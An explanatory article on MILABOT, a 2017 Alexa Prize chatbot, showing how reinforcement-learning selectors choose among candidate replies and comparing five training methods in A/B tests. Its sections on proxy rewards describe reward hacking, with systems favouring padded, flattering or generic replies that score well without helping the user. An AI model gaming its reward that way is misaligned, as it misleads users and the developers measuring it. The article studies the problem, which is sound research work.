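# Choosing among candidate chatbot replies with reinforcement learning, and how a learned conversation-quality reward gets gamed

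## Candidate replies, value models and proxy rewards

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Many compose a single reply to each message, while others prepare several candidate responses and send only one. Response models produce the candidates, and a selector, which can be a handwritten rule or a trained model, picks among them. Training a selector requires a score for how good each reply was, but conversation quality can't be measured directly, so developers use proxies such as ratings, clicks or the length of the chat. Selecting for a proxy can improve conversations, but it can also favor replies that score well without making the conversation better.

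### One turn of an ensemble system

An ensemble dialogue system combines response models of different kinds. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, a system with 22 response models that a Montreal university team entered in Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize competition. Some of the models fill in templates, some retrieve a sentence from existing text, and others generate a reply word by word. At each turn, the models receive the dialogue so far, and most return a candidate reply. The system then checks for a priority response that overrides the rest, such as the stock answer to "What is your name?". If there is none, the selector scores every candidate, and the system typically sends the highest-scoring one.

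The candidates can vary widely in quality. In one example, the user has just mentioned owning two rabbits. One response model returns the fact that male rabbits are called bucks, another returns "Would you like to see them?", a template produces "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", and a model built on Reddit conversations produces "bye doggie". Even a selector that only avoids the last of these helps, but no selector can do better than the best candidate.

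### Why choosing a reply means looking ahead

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, from the results of its actions, which actions bring the highest total score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the basic terms, which apply directly to conversation. The state is the situation in which the system must choose, in practice the dialogue history. The action is sending one of the candidate replies. After each action, the system receives a reward, which is a single number, and the user's answer creates a new state with new candidates. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, here the selector.

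The goal is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the conversation, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the reply sent now, r₂ the reward for the next reply, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, rewards from distant turns count almost as much as the immediate one. Serban and colleagues multiply the first reward by γ as well, which scales every return by the same factor and leaves the ranking of replies unchanged.

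The action value, or Q-value, of a reply is the return to expect if the system sends it now and the same selector makes all the later choices. Writing h for the dialogue history and a for a candidate, the greedy rule is:

send the candidate a for which Q(h, a) is highest.

Serban and colleagues illustrate the need to look ahead with a user who asks to talk about politics. A political joke may please the user for one turn, after which the system's inability to debate politics becomes plain. A short news story pleases less at first, but it may lead the user to ask factual questions, which the system handles better. Some invented rewards make the trade-off concrete:

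| Reply | Reward now | Reward next turn | Return at γ = 0.5 | Return at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political joke | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| News story | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the joke is worth 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and the story 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the greedy rule sends the story. With 0.1, the penalty for the joke shrinks to a tenth of its size and the joke wins by 0.9 to 0.48. The two replies tie at one third, so the result depends on the discount factor the developers choose. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018), the condensed account of MILABOT, lists 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as the values tried, and the story wins here only with 0.5. The 0.8 that the story earns on the next turn also depends on the rest of the system, because a chatbot that answered factual questions badly would not earn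 it. An action value therefore depends on both the reply and the system that sends it.

Developers have to estimate action values. In a small problem, they can average the returns that followed each action in each state. Averaging is impractical in open conversation because few histories recur, and even when one does, the candidates may differ, since some response models produce their output partly at random. Developers instead train a value model, usually a neural network, that takes a history and a candidate as input and outputs an estimate of Q. They often train it on recorded conversations conducted by an earlier selector, which is called off-policy learning. The records show how users reacted to the replies they received, but not how they would have reacted to the other candidates.

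### Selecting replies and retraining the generator

Ranking candidates by immediate quality, meaning only how well each one answers the last message, puts the joke first, while ranking by expected return can put the news story first. Both methods score each candidate and send the one with the highest score, and either can use the same neural network. They differ in which score the network learns to predict.

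Retraining the generator differs from selecting among its replies because it changes the model that writes them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is, so they don't have to ask a person each time. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The retrained model writes differently even when it produces only one reply. A selector leaves the response models unchanged, so removing it restores the old behaviour.

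Standard RLHF trains a generator for the quality of a single response, with no planning over a whole conversation. Lambert explains that one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, so the reply does not lead to another prompt, and there is usually no discounting. Some versions of RLHF do cover several turns. A selector trained on returns can also take later turns into account, without changing the candidate replies.

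Best-of-N combines elements of both approaches. The system draws N candidates from one generator, scores each with a reward model and sends the top one. It uses no templates or competing response models, and it leaves the generator unchanged. Selection still changes the replies users see, and developers usually measure that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's replies, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. Two identical systems have a divergence of zero. If the new system always sends a reply that the old one sent half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is large when the new system often sends replies that the old one almost never sent. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward to limit how far the model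 drifts from its starting point.

### Where the rewards come from

Annotators can judge every candidate reply, including those the system never sent. For MILABOT, paid crowd workers read the last few lines of a recorded conversation and rated four candidates for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. But such labels don't account for what happens next, and they reflect a bystander's opinion instead of the user's. Serban and colleagues found that the workers often overrated generic replies that would fit any topic. Such replies are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated, and people who rate single turns don't experience the repetition.

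Other annotators compare two replies and mark the better one. The reward model is then trained to score the chosen reply above the rejected one. The method appeals largely because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. However, the label only shows which reply is better, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong.

Users score the whole conversation at the end, so it is hard to work out which reply earned the score. Serban and colleagues say that a single misunderstanding in the last turn could lower the score of an otherwise excellent conversation. They also list influences that have little to do with the choice of reply, including speech recognition errors and the user's mood. Rating was optional, and users could stop the application without giving a score. The researchers thought it likely that those who did so had found the system very poor or found that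 it lacked a feature they expected. If so, the remaining scores overstate how satisfied users were.

Clicks, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies shown side by side, apply to a particular reply and take almost no effort. They come only from users who bother to click, and they don't record why the user clicked, so a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for a flattering one.

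The system can record whether any user keeps chatting, closes the tab or repeats a question, without asking for feedback. This behaviour is harder to interpret, since someone may keep talking because they enjoy the conversation or because their question is still unanswered. Lambert also worries that developers may use such implicit signals without examining how the signals will interact with the setting they came from once a model trained on them is deployed.

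### Proxy rewards and what goes wrong with them

All of these numbers are proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for the quality that developers want. A reward model trained on them adds a second approximation, because it predicts labels or scores that themselves only approximate quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true reward of an output minus its proxy reward. The gap varies from reply to reply, and selection can exploit that variation.

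Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy through features that do not make the conversation better. Common examples include padding a reply with extra words and agreeing with whatever the user says. Overoptimisation means selecting or training so hard on the proxy that true quality stops rising, or falls, while the score keeps going up. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

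Researchers do not agree on where hacking begins. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which concerns what could happen. A proxy is hackable if there are two possible policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no improvement on the proxy can leave the owner worse off. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Across all policies that may choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. By this standard practically every measure of conversation quality is hackable, and what matters in practice is whether a given selector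 actually does harm.

Two later definitions address that directly, and they can disagree. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) covers methods with an adjustable strength, such as the number of candidates in best-of-N. It defines hacking as starting at the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward still rises. A chatbot that improves a great deal as its selector gets more candidates, then loses part of that gain, has hacked its reward by the second definition but not the first. An operator needs the second definition to decide how many candidates to use, while the first bears on whether to use the selector at all.

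An imperfect reward model need not be hacked at all, because its errors may be mere noise. Suppose each score is the true quality of the reply plus a random error unrelated to the reply, with both averaging zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if both follow bell curves, then

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

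where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. The winning candidate disappoints for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. It is still better, on average, than a candidate with a lower score, so harder selection continues to help, only by less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat, since one can allow for the error with ordinary Bayesian statistics.

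Exploitation involves errors that follow a pattern. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model extends this rule to lengths outside its training data, where extra words add nothing. Selection or training then favours the replies that the model overrates most, so true quality can fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to account for most of the decline they measured, and they had seen trained models produce very long answers where short ones would have been better.

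*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that random error can lower quality without any exploitation if extreme errors are common enough. When the error has a thicker tail than true quality, higher-scoring choices are worse among the very top scores. A fall in quality is therefore strong evidence of exploitation, but not proof. The annotators' labels can also be wrong. A reward model could predict them perfectly and still favour bland replies because the annotators overrated them, and more labels of the same kind would not correct that.

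To detect any of this, developers need a measure of quality other than the score that the selector maximises. They usually run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to versions of a system and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen outcome measures quality. If developers train a selector to prolong conversations and then judge it by their length, it can pass the test even if users don't enjoy the conversations more.

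## MILABOT: five ways to train a reply selector

MILABOT's developers had about 200,000 crowdworker labels on single replies, but only a few thousand whole conversations with a user's score. They built one scoring network and trained it in five ways on different combinations of these data. The five selectors choose among the same candidates and differ mainly in the reward used to train them, so comparing them is a useful test of how much the choice of proxy matters.

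### Response models and priority replies

Most of the 22 response models retrieve text that already exists. In one exchange, MILABOT asks about the user's favourite movie and the user answers "star wars movie". Alicebot, which fills in handwritten templates, offers "What did you like about the robots in that movie?". Elizabot, a version of Eliza, the 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, offers "How does that make you feel?". BoWFactGenerator searches about 2,500 stored facts and returns the telephone dialling code for Antarctica. Initiatorbot, which stores 40 opening questions, offers a question about how the user's day was, and BoWEscapePlan, which stores 35 all-purpose replies, offers "I don't have an answer for this."

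Several response models choose among their own candidates before the selector scores anything. Most VHRED models retrieve ten or twenty replies from similar dialogues and return the one that a neural network rates as most probable. GRUQuestionGenerator, which generates questions word by word, writes two and returns the more probable one. These choices are not always good. Serban and colleagues collected 12,000 labels to train BoWEscapePlan to pick the all-purpose reply that best fits a given message, but the trained classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with the labels, hardly better than picking at random. The selector can reject BoWEscapePlan's reply, but it can't replace it with a better one from the same list.

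Some response models can mark a reply as priority, in which case the system returns it without using the selector. If several replies are marked, a fixed order decides between them. Evibot, which forwards the user's words to Amazon's question-answering service Evi, marks its reply when it has a valid answer to a question containing a word such as "who" or "what". Initiatorbot does so when the user says hello, and Storybot when the user asks for a story. SkipThoughtBooks compares each message with 315 trigger phrases and returns prepared replies, partly because an early competition rule barred the chatbots from stating opinions on politics or religion. Handwritten rules therefore cover the turns where the developers knew what they wanted, and the learned selector handles the rest, so a user's score for the conversation reflects both.

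### The scoring network

The scoring network takes as input 1,458 features of the dialogue history and one candidate. Many are averages of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), taken over the candidate, the user's last message and longer stretches of the dialogue. Others record whether the candidate shares any word, word pair or name with the dialogue, or flag negations, question words and replies made up only of stop words (common words such as "the" and "you"). One group encodes which response model wrote the candidate, combined with the type of message the user sent, so the network can learn to score Evibot's replies higher after a question than after a greeting.

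A layer of 500 units processes the features, and a layer of 20 units compresses the result. The network uses those 20 units to compute five probabilities, one for each label a crowd worker could give. The final score is a weighted sum of the 20 units and the five probabilities. Serban and colleagues tried deeper and shallower networks, which did worse. They had to keep scoring under 150 milliseconds because slow replies could frustrate users, and this ruled out large networks that read the text directly. They left out the speech recogniser's confidence because a selector that coped better with misheard speech might have earned higher user scores for that reason alone, making the selectors harder to compare.

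The layer sizes also determine how much each training method can change. Not counting constants, the network has 1,458 × 500 = 729,000 weights between the input and the first hidden layer, 10,000 between the two hidden layers, 100 leading to the label probabilities and 25 leading to the final score. All five methods start from weights learned on the crowd labels, and the later ones adjust only the small final layers. Even a selector trained on users' scores therefore represents each reply using features originally learned to predict crowd workers' opinions.

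Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, a journal article on the same experiments, gave the methods new names:

| Method | Name in 2020 | What the selector learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised AMT | Supervised | Crowd workers' labels for single replies |
| Supervised Learned Reward | Q-Function Approx. | A model's prediction of the user's final score |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | REINFORCE | The user's actual final score |
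| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | REINFORCE Critic | A model's prediction of the user's final score |
| Q-learning AMT | Bottleneck Simulator | Predicted crowd labels over simulated conversations |

### The labels and their correction by hand

AMT stands for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The team took real conversations between Alexa users and early versions of MILABOT, kept only turns without a priority reply, and had the response models produce candidates for each. Workers saw at most the last four utterances and rated the candidates from 1 to 5, where 1 meant inappropriate or senseless, 3 acceptable and 5 excellent. Three quarters of the dialogues were a random sample, so common exchanges appeared repeatedly and received several ratings. The team excluded duplicates from the remaining quarter. Of the 199,678 labels collected, the team used 137,549 for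 training, 23,298 for choosing settings and 38,831 for testing.

Reading through the labels, the researchers found the generous ratings for generic replies described earlier, and they changed the data by hand. Four response models produced most of the overrated replies: Alicebot, Elizabot, BoWEscapePlan and VHREDSubtitles, which retrieves lines from movie subtitles. The researchers changed every 5 given to these models' replies to a 4. They took one level off the label of any reply made up only of stop words. They also capped the labels of BoWMovies, which answers questions about films, at 2 because a bug had affected it during the rating.

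The researchers made this correction to the proxy reward before anyone trained a selector on it, but the correction is blunt. It takes a point from an Alicebot reply that deserved its 5 as well as from the bland ones, and it usually leaves a bland reply's 4 unchanged. Because the network receives the response model's identity as an input, it can also learn to give lower scores to all replies from those four models, or to keep marking down BoWMovies after someone has fixed the bug. The researchers objected to generic replies mainly because they become tiresome when repeated, but the correction deducts the same amount the first time as the fifth.

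A rival team in the same competition put its correction into the selector instead. Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2017), in *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue*, warn that rankers that judge one turn at a time often favour "safe, but dull responses". The handwritten scoring formula for their system, Alana, subtracts points from replies that resemble a list of dull ones such as "I don't know". It also penalises repetition by subtracting points from replies that resemble what Alana has just said.

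Another option is to have annotators judge more than one quality. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, uses separate labels for whether a reply is sensible and whether it is specific. For comparison, it includes GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". When a user asks whether they look nerdy, "I don't know" counts as sensible but not specific. The second label identifies bland replies directly, so developers don't have to guess which response models to mark down.

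### Supervised AMT

Supervised AMT trains the network to predict the corrected labels. If x stands for the features of a candidate and y for its label, training looks for the weights that maximise

Σ log P(y | x),

the sum, over all training labels, of the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label actually chosen. No data existed for the final score, so the team fixed its weights:

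score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅,

where p₁ to p₅ are the five label probabilities. Suppose the network gives Alicebot's question about the robots the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.15. Its score is then 3.5. If the Antarctic dialling code gets 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it scores 2.3, and the selector sends the question.

The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the workers' ratings in the test set. About 8 percent of the replies that Supervised AMT selected were excellent, more than twice the share for random choice or for simple rules that favour Evibot and Alicebot. About 46 percent were still poor or very poor. The authors thought both the selector and the candidates could be improved.

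A scorer that predicts ratings well on average can still give its highest score to a bad reply. ADEM, which Serban and colleagues describe as closely related to their network, also predicts a human rating for a reply, but it compares the reply with a reference written by a person. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) describes a search for the replies that ADEM scored highest. Human annotators gave those replies an average of 1.9 out of 5 across 250 samples. MILABOT's selector was less exposed to this problem because it chose among at most 22 candidates at each turn, and a small pool contains fewer bad replies with high scores.

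### Supervised Learned Reward

Crowd labels might have little to do with what users thought of the conversation, so the team also used the users' own scores. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's account of the competition, gives the question users were asked: "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Users answered aloud with one to five stars, and Amazon added support for fractions because many people said things like "three and a half". The score measures how much users wanted to talk to the bot again, which is broader than the quality of its replies.

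The team had 4,340 conversations with scores and used 3,255 of them to train a reward model, g. It is a linear regression, a weighted sum of features, and it predicts the final score R from the dialogue history h and the reply a at any turn. Training minimises the squared error over every turn of every conversation:

Σ (g(h, a) − R)².

All replies in a conversation share one target, so if a user gave 2 stars, even the good replies are labeled 2. The team relied on these errors averaging out over many conversations. To make better use of limited data, it trained five versions of the model on different portions of the training set and averaged their predictions.

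With so few conversations, the researchers limited the model to 23 features. Nine describe the reply: the five label probabilities from Supervised AMT, a flag for priority replies, a flag for generic replies, the reply's length in words, and the square root of that length. The other 14 describe the user's last message, such as its sentiment or signs of confusion, and how long the conversation has lasted. Because the model is linear, those 14 add the same amount to every candidate at a given turn, so they help predict the score but cannot change which candidate ranks first. Users' scores can therefore change the reward model's ranking only through the weights on the label probabilities, the generic flag and length.

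The reward model doesn't choose replies itself. The team started from the Supervised AMT network, whose score for a candidate is f(h, a), and adjusted it to match the reward model's predictions by minimising

Σ (f(h, a) − g(h, a))².

Serban and colleagues print "arg max" in front of both sums, but this is a misprint, since their text says that they minimise the squared error. The 2020 article repeats the misprint in both formulas. The adjusted network uses all 1,458 features and can rank candidates differently from the reward model it imitates. Serban and colleagues expected it to choose better than the reward model would have, because it had first been trained on the crowd labels. The reward model was still a weak target, since it predicted users' scores only slightly better than a constant guess.

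Alana's developers dealt with the same shortage of detail more crudely. They labeled every reply in a conversation rated 4 or 5 stars as positive and every reply in one rated 1 or 2 stars as negative, then trained a linear classifier on 60,000 examples. In live use, the classifier's average rating was 3.28 over 272 conversations, compared with 3.26 over 191 for the handwritten formula. Papaioannou and colleagues took this as proof that noisy ratings can improve a system, but a difference of 0.02 on so few conversations could easily be chance.

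### Off-policy REINFORCE

REINFORCE is a classic reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a selector directly, without first estimating how good each reply is. It needs a selector that chooses at random, with better odds for better replies. MILABOT's version turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | h) = exp(f(h, a)/λ) / Σ exp(f(h, a′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all candidates a′ and the temperature λ controls how even the odds are. With a high temperature, all candidates have similar chances, and with a very low one the top candidate nearly always wins. After training, the team removed the randomness and always sent the top candidate to users.

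Training goes through recorded replies and makes each one more likely in proportion to the reward it earned:

change in weights ∝ c · r · ∇ log π(a | h).

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make reply a more probable, r is the reward, and c is the importance weight. Because the user's score and the rewards derived from it are never negative, no update directly lowers a reply's probability. A reply becomes less probable only when updates favor other replies more strongly or more often.

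The importance weight corrects for the fact that a different selector conducted the recorded conversations. Suppose the old selector had a 20 percent chance of sending a certain reply and the new one has a 40 percent chance. The reply then turns up in the recordings half as often as it would under the new selector, so it should count double:

c = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h) = 0.40 / 0.20 = 2.

This works only if the old selector gave every reply some chance of being sent, because a reply it never sent can't be reweighted. The two selectors used to collect the data met this condition by occasionally sending a random candidate. The team also needed a record of the probabilities, which no other method used, according to Serban and colleagues.

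To be exact, the weight at a given turn should also account for the chance of reaching that point in the conversation, which means multiplying the ratios for all turns so far. Over ten turns, a ratio of 2 at each turn gives a product of 1,024, and a ratio of one half gives about 0.001. A handful of conversations would then outweigh the rest, and a slightly different sample could produce a quite different selector. The team therefore kept only the ratio for the current turn. This makes training much more stable, but it weights a reply at turn ten as though the new selector would have reached the same point in the same conversation.

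The reward also needed work, because a user's score arrives only at the end. Serban and colleagues divided it evenly among the turns, with an exception for replies that seemed to annoy the user:

r = 0 if the user's next message has negative sentiment, and r = R/T otherwise,

where T is the number of turns. In a 20-turn conversation with a score of 4, each reply earns 0.2, except that a reply followed by an angry remark earns nothing. The exception supplies information about individual replies that the final score lacks. It can also misfire, since a user who says something sad about a lost pet isn't necessarily complaining about the chatbot.

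Dividing the score by the number of turns can favor replies from short conversations, even when those conversations are worse. Each reply in a 10-turn conversation with a score of 3 gets a reward of 0.3, while each reply in a 40-turn conversation with a score of 5 gets 0.125. Other things being equal, training reinforces the replies from the shorter, worse conversation more strongly. In the short account of MILABOT, Serban and colleagues give the update with the whole score R instead, which would avoid this effect.

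The team used more than five thousand conversations from 30 June to 24 July 2017. To avoid overfitting, they retrained only the roughly one hundred weights that produce the five label probabilities.

Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward uses the same algorithm and conversations, but replaces the user's score with the reward model's prediction:

r = 0 if the user's next message has negative sentiment, and r = g(h, a) otherwise.

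Each reply now receives a full predicted score instead of a share of the actual one, so longer conversations no longer shrink the reward. The predicted score also varies with the features of each reply. But the selector can now learn the reward model's mistakes, and the sentiment rule corrects them only where the user complained.

### Q-learning in a simulator

Q-learning AMT learns from simulated conversations. A complete simulator would have to write the user's next message, which Serban and colleagues consider about as hard as finding a good reply. Their simulator, the Abstract Discourse Markov Decision Process (a Markov decision process is a formal model of states, actions and rewards), predicts only the message's dialogue act, its sentiment and whether it is generic. There are ten types of dialogue act, such as a greeting, a request or a personal question, and three sentiments (negative,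 neutral and positive), which gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 abstract states. The simulator takes the actual words from recorded conversations.

One simulated turn, with invented numbers, runs as follows.

1. The current abstract state is a neutral, non-generic statement.
2. The simulator picks a random recorded dialogue whose last message fits this description, here the exchange that ends with "star wars movie".
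3. The selector scores the candidates for that dialogue and sends the highest, Alicebot's question about the robots. One time in ten it sends a random candidate instead, so that training covers other options.
4. The Supervised AMT network supplies the reward. It gives the question the same label probabilities as before, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.15, and the simulator multiplies them by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The reward is −0.10 − 0.10 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.5.
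5. The simulator draws one label at random from these probabilities, say "good". The label doesn't affect the reward, but it helps to predict what the user does next, because very poor replies often make people say "What?".
6. Three small neural networks predict the dialogue act, sentiment and genericness of the next message. The simulator draws from their predictions and gets, for example, a positive, non-generic statement.

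The next turn starts from a new recorded dialogue that fits this state. Q-learning then compares the selector's estimate for the robot question with a target built from the reward and the best option at the next turn:

target = r + γ · max Q(h′, a′),

where h′ is the new dialogue and a′ ranges over its candidates. If the best of them has an estimated value of 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the target is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the old estimate was 0.7, training raises it. With γ = 0.1 the target is only 0.56, and the same experience lowers it.

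The team fitted the three small networks to 499,757 recorded transitions from one turn to the next. It measured their accuracy by perplexity, which expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. The networks reached 19.51, against 23.87 for a model that always predicts the average frequencies. Serban and colleagues conclude that the dialogue and the reply have a significant effect on the next state. The gain is modest, however, and most of what happens next in the simulator is chance, which limits what the selector can learn about the consequences of its choices.

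Borrowing recorded dialogues has another drawback. The abstract state contains no topic apart from a category for politics, so a simulated conversation can jump from Star Wars to someone's dinner between turns. The new dialogue also doesn't contain the reply the selector has just sent. If the selector sends "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" five times in a row, the recorded user who answers the fifth has not heard the previous four. The simulation can reflect the tedium of repetition only indirectly, if generic replies tend to provoke negative or generic answers even the first time.

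### Why the team expected the simulator to help

The argument for the simulator is based on the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error that more data of the same kind would not remove. Variance is error that depends on which examples the team collected. Supervised AMT has low variance because it learns from well over a hundred thousand labels for individual replies, but high bias because those labels do not measure satisfaction with a conversation. Off-policy REINFORCE optimizes users' scores directly, so it has little bias apart from what truncation adds. Its variance is high because it must learn how to choose every reply from a few thousand scores, which also depend on many things other than the replies. The two methods with a learned reward fall in between.

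The simulator was meant to reduce the bias of the labels without taking on the variance of the scores. It keeps the plentiful labels as its reward and adds an estimate of what follows each reply, which the labels lack. That estimate comes from half a million transitions, which are available even for conversations that nobody scored. Using only 60 abstract states also reduces the amount of data needed, which grows with the number of dialogue histories times 60. Counting transitions between complete histories would require data that grows with the square of the number of histories.

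In the 2020 article, Serban and colleagues back this up with a theorem. It bounds the largest gap between the true optimal action values and those that are optimal in the simulator by a sum of four errors:

- the spread in true value among dialogues that share an abstract state;
- the variance from estimating transitions on limited data;
- the bias from learning transitions under the old selector's choices;
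- the bias that would remain with unlimited data because 60 states cannot describe every transition.

More states would reduce the first and last errors but require more data. The selector itself still reads the full dialogue, which matters. A selector restricted to the 60 states and 52 reply categories chose replies with an average crowd label of 1.85, compared with 2.63 for Supervised AMT.

The theorem bounds the harm from simulating conversations badly, but not the harm from a reward that measures the wrong thing. In MILABOT, the reward is the Supervised AMT score minus 3, as the multipliers in step 4 imply, and it doesn't use users' scores. Ram and colleagues write that MILABOT's reinforcement learning ranker was trained on conversation ratings, which is true of Off-policy REINFORCE but not of Q-learning AMT. The team even chose among versions of Q-learning AMT by their average return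 in the simulator. If crowd workers overrate some kind of reply and the hand correction misses it, Q-learning counts the error at the current turn and again, discounted, at each later turn it expects.

The simulator also gives little weight to rewards more than a few turns ahead. With a discount factor of γ and the same reward at every turn, all future turns together would count γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the present one. The team tried discount factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which give 1/9, 1/4 and 1. Even at 0.5, a reward five turns away counts for about 3 percent of its value. The same factor multiplies the errors in the theorem, so a low discount factor limits the harm from a poor simulator, but it also makes the selector ignore most of the conversation.

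Q-learning AMT is very close to Supervised AMT. To avoid overfitting, the team let Q-learning change only 25 of the roughly 739,000 weights, the ones that combine 20 units and five label probabilities into the final score. Q-learning adjusted them using a turn or two of simulated future conversation. Yet in the first test with users, Q-learning AMT earned the highest average score of all the selectors, while Supervised AMT scored below a simple handwritten rule.

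## MILABOT with real users: what the learned reward selected

MILABOT's developers compared the selectors on recorded data, then ran three A/B tests with Alexa users in July and August 2017. Q-learning AMT had the highest average score in the first test, but Off-policy REINFORCE scored higher in the second, and the two scored almost the same in the third. Supervised Learned Reward, which the team had trained to match predicted user scores, came last in the first test and was not included in the other two.

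### Estimates made before the tests

The first check scored the selectors using the crowd workers' labels. For each dialogue in the test set, the selector chose one of the replies workers had rated, and its score was that reply's label. Supervised AMT averaged 2.63, Off-policy REINFORCE 2.61 and Q-learning AMT 2.64. A handwritten rule, which sends Evibot's reply if there is one and Alicebot's otherwise, averaged 2.25. On the harder dialogues, where neither Evibot nor Alicebot had a good reply, the learned selectors averaged 2.30 to 2.35 and the rule 1.79. Training had helped the selectors find good replies from the ensemble's other models, but the three had nearly the same average scores.

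The second check estimated users' scores from old conversations by multiplying the reward at each recorded turn by the importance weight and adding up the results. The same sum with every reward set to 1 gave an estimate of the number of turns, excluding priority replies. The third check ran 500 conversations in the simulator built for Q-learning.

| Selector | Estimated user score | Estimated turns | Simulated reward per reply |
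|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy REINFORCE | 2.45 | 10.08 | −0.16 |
| Q-learning AMT | 2.08 | 8.28 | −0.15 |
| Supervised AMT | 2.06 | 8.19 | −0.15 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | 1.29 | 5.02 | −0.28 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | 0.94 | 3.66 | −0.73 |
| Handwritten rule | – | – | −0.29 |
| Random choice | – | – | −0.87 |

Serban and colleagues advise taking REINFORCE's lead in estimated score "with a grain of salt", because truncating the weights biases the estimate and because they trained REINFORCE to maximise that same estimate. Another reason to doubt the lead is that the estimated score per estimated turn is between 0.24 and 0.26 for all five selectors, so nearly all the variation in the scores comes from differences in the estimated number of turns.

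With enough data, all five selectors would get the same estimated turns, the average length of the recorded conversations, because the weights average 1 for any new selector. Suppose the old selector sends two replies 80 and 20 percent of the time, and the new one would send them 40 and 60 percent of the time. The weights are 0.5 and 3, and their average over the recordings is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. In a small sample, some of the rare replies with large weights are missing, so a selector that prefers those replies gets too low an estimate. The estimate for Supervised Learned Reward may therefore be 0.94 mainly because it chose replies the old selectors seldom sent.

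The simulator takes its reward from Supervised AMT's own scores, so no selector can beat Supervised AMT on reward per reply. But Supervised Learned Reward started from Supervised AMT's weights, and after training on predicted user scores it had lost about four fifths of Supervised AMT's advantage over random choice. In the 2020 article, Serban and colleagues took this loss as a sign that the reward model did not perform well.

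### Three A/B tests

The system randomly assigned each conversation to a selector. All the selectors in a test ran over the same days, and the team discarded scores from returning users so that each person counted once. The figures after ± are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the message counts include both sides of the conversation.

| Test (2017) | Selector | User score | Messages | Negative user messages |
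|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | Q-learning AMT | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 | 5.4% |
| | Handwritten rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 | 5.6% |
| | Off-policy REINFORCE | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 | 6.3% |
| | Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 | 6.9% |
| | Supervised AMT | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 | 8.1% |
| | Supervised Learned Reward | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 | 6.5% |
| 6 to 15 August | Off-policy REINFORCE | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 34.5 | 8.0% |
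| | Q-learning AMT | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 31.8 | 7.6% |
| 15 to 21 August | Q-learning AMT | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 33.7 | 6.7% |
| | Off-policy REINFORCE | 3.03 ± 0.18 | 30.9 | 7.4% |

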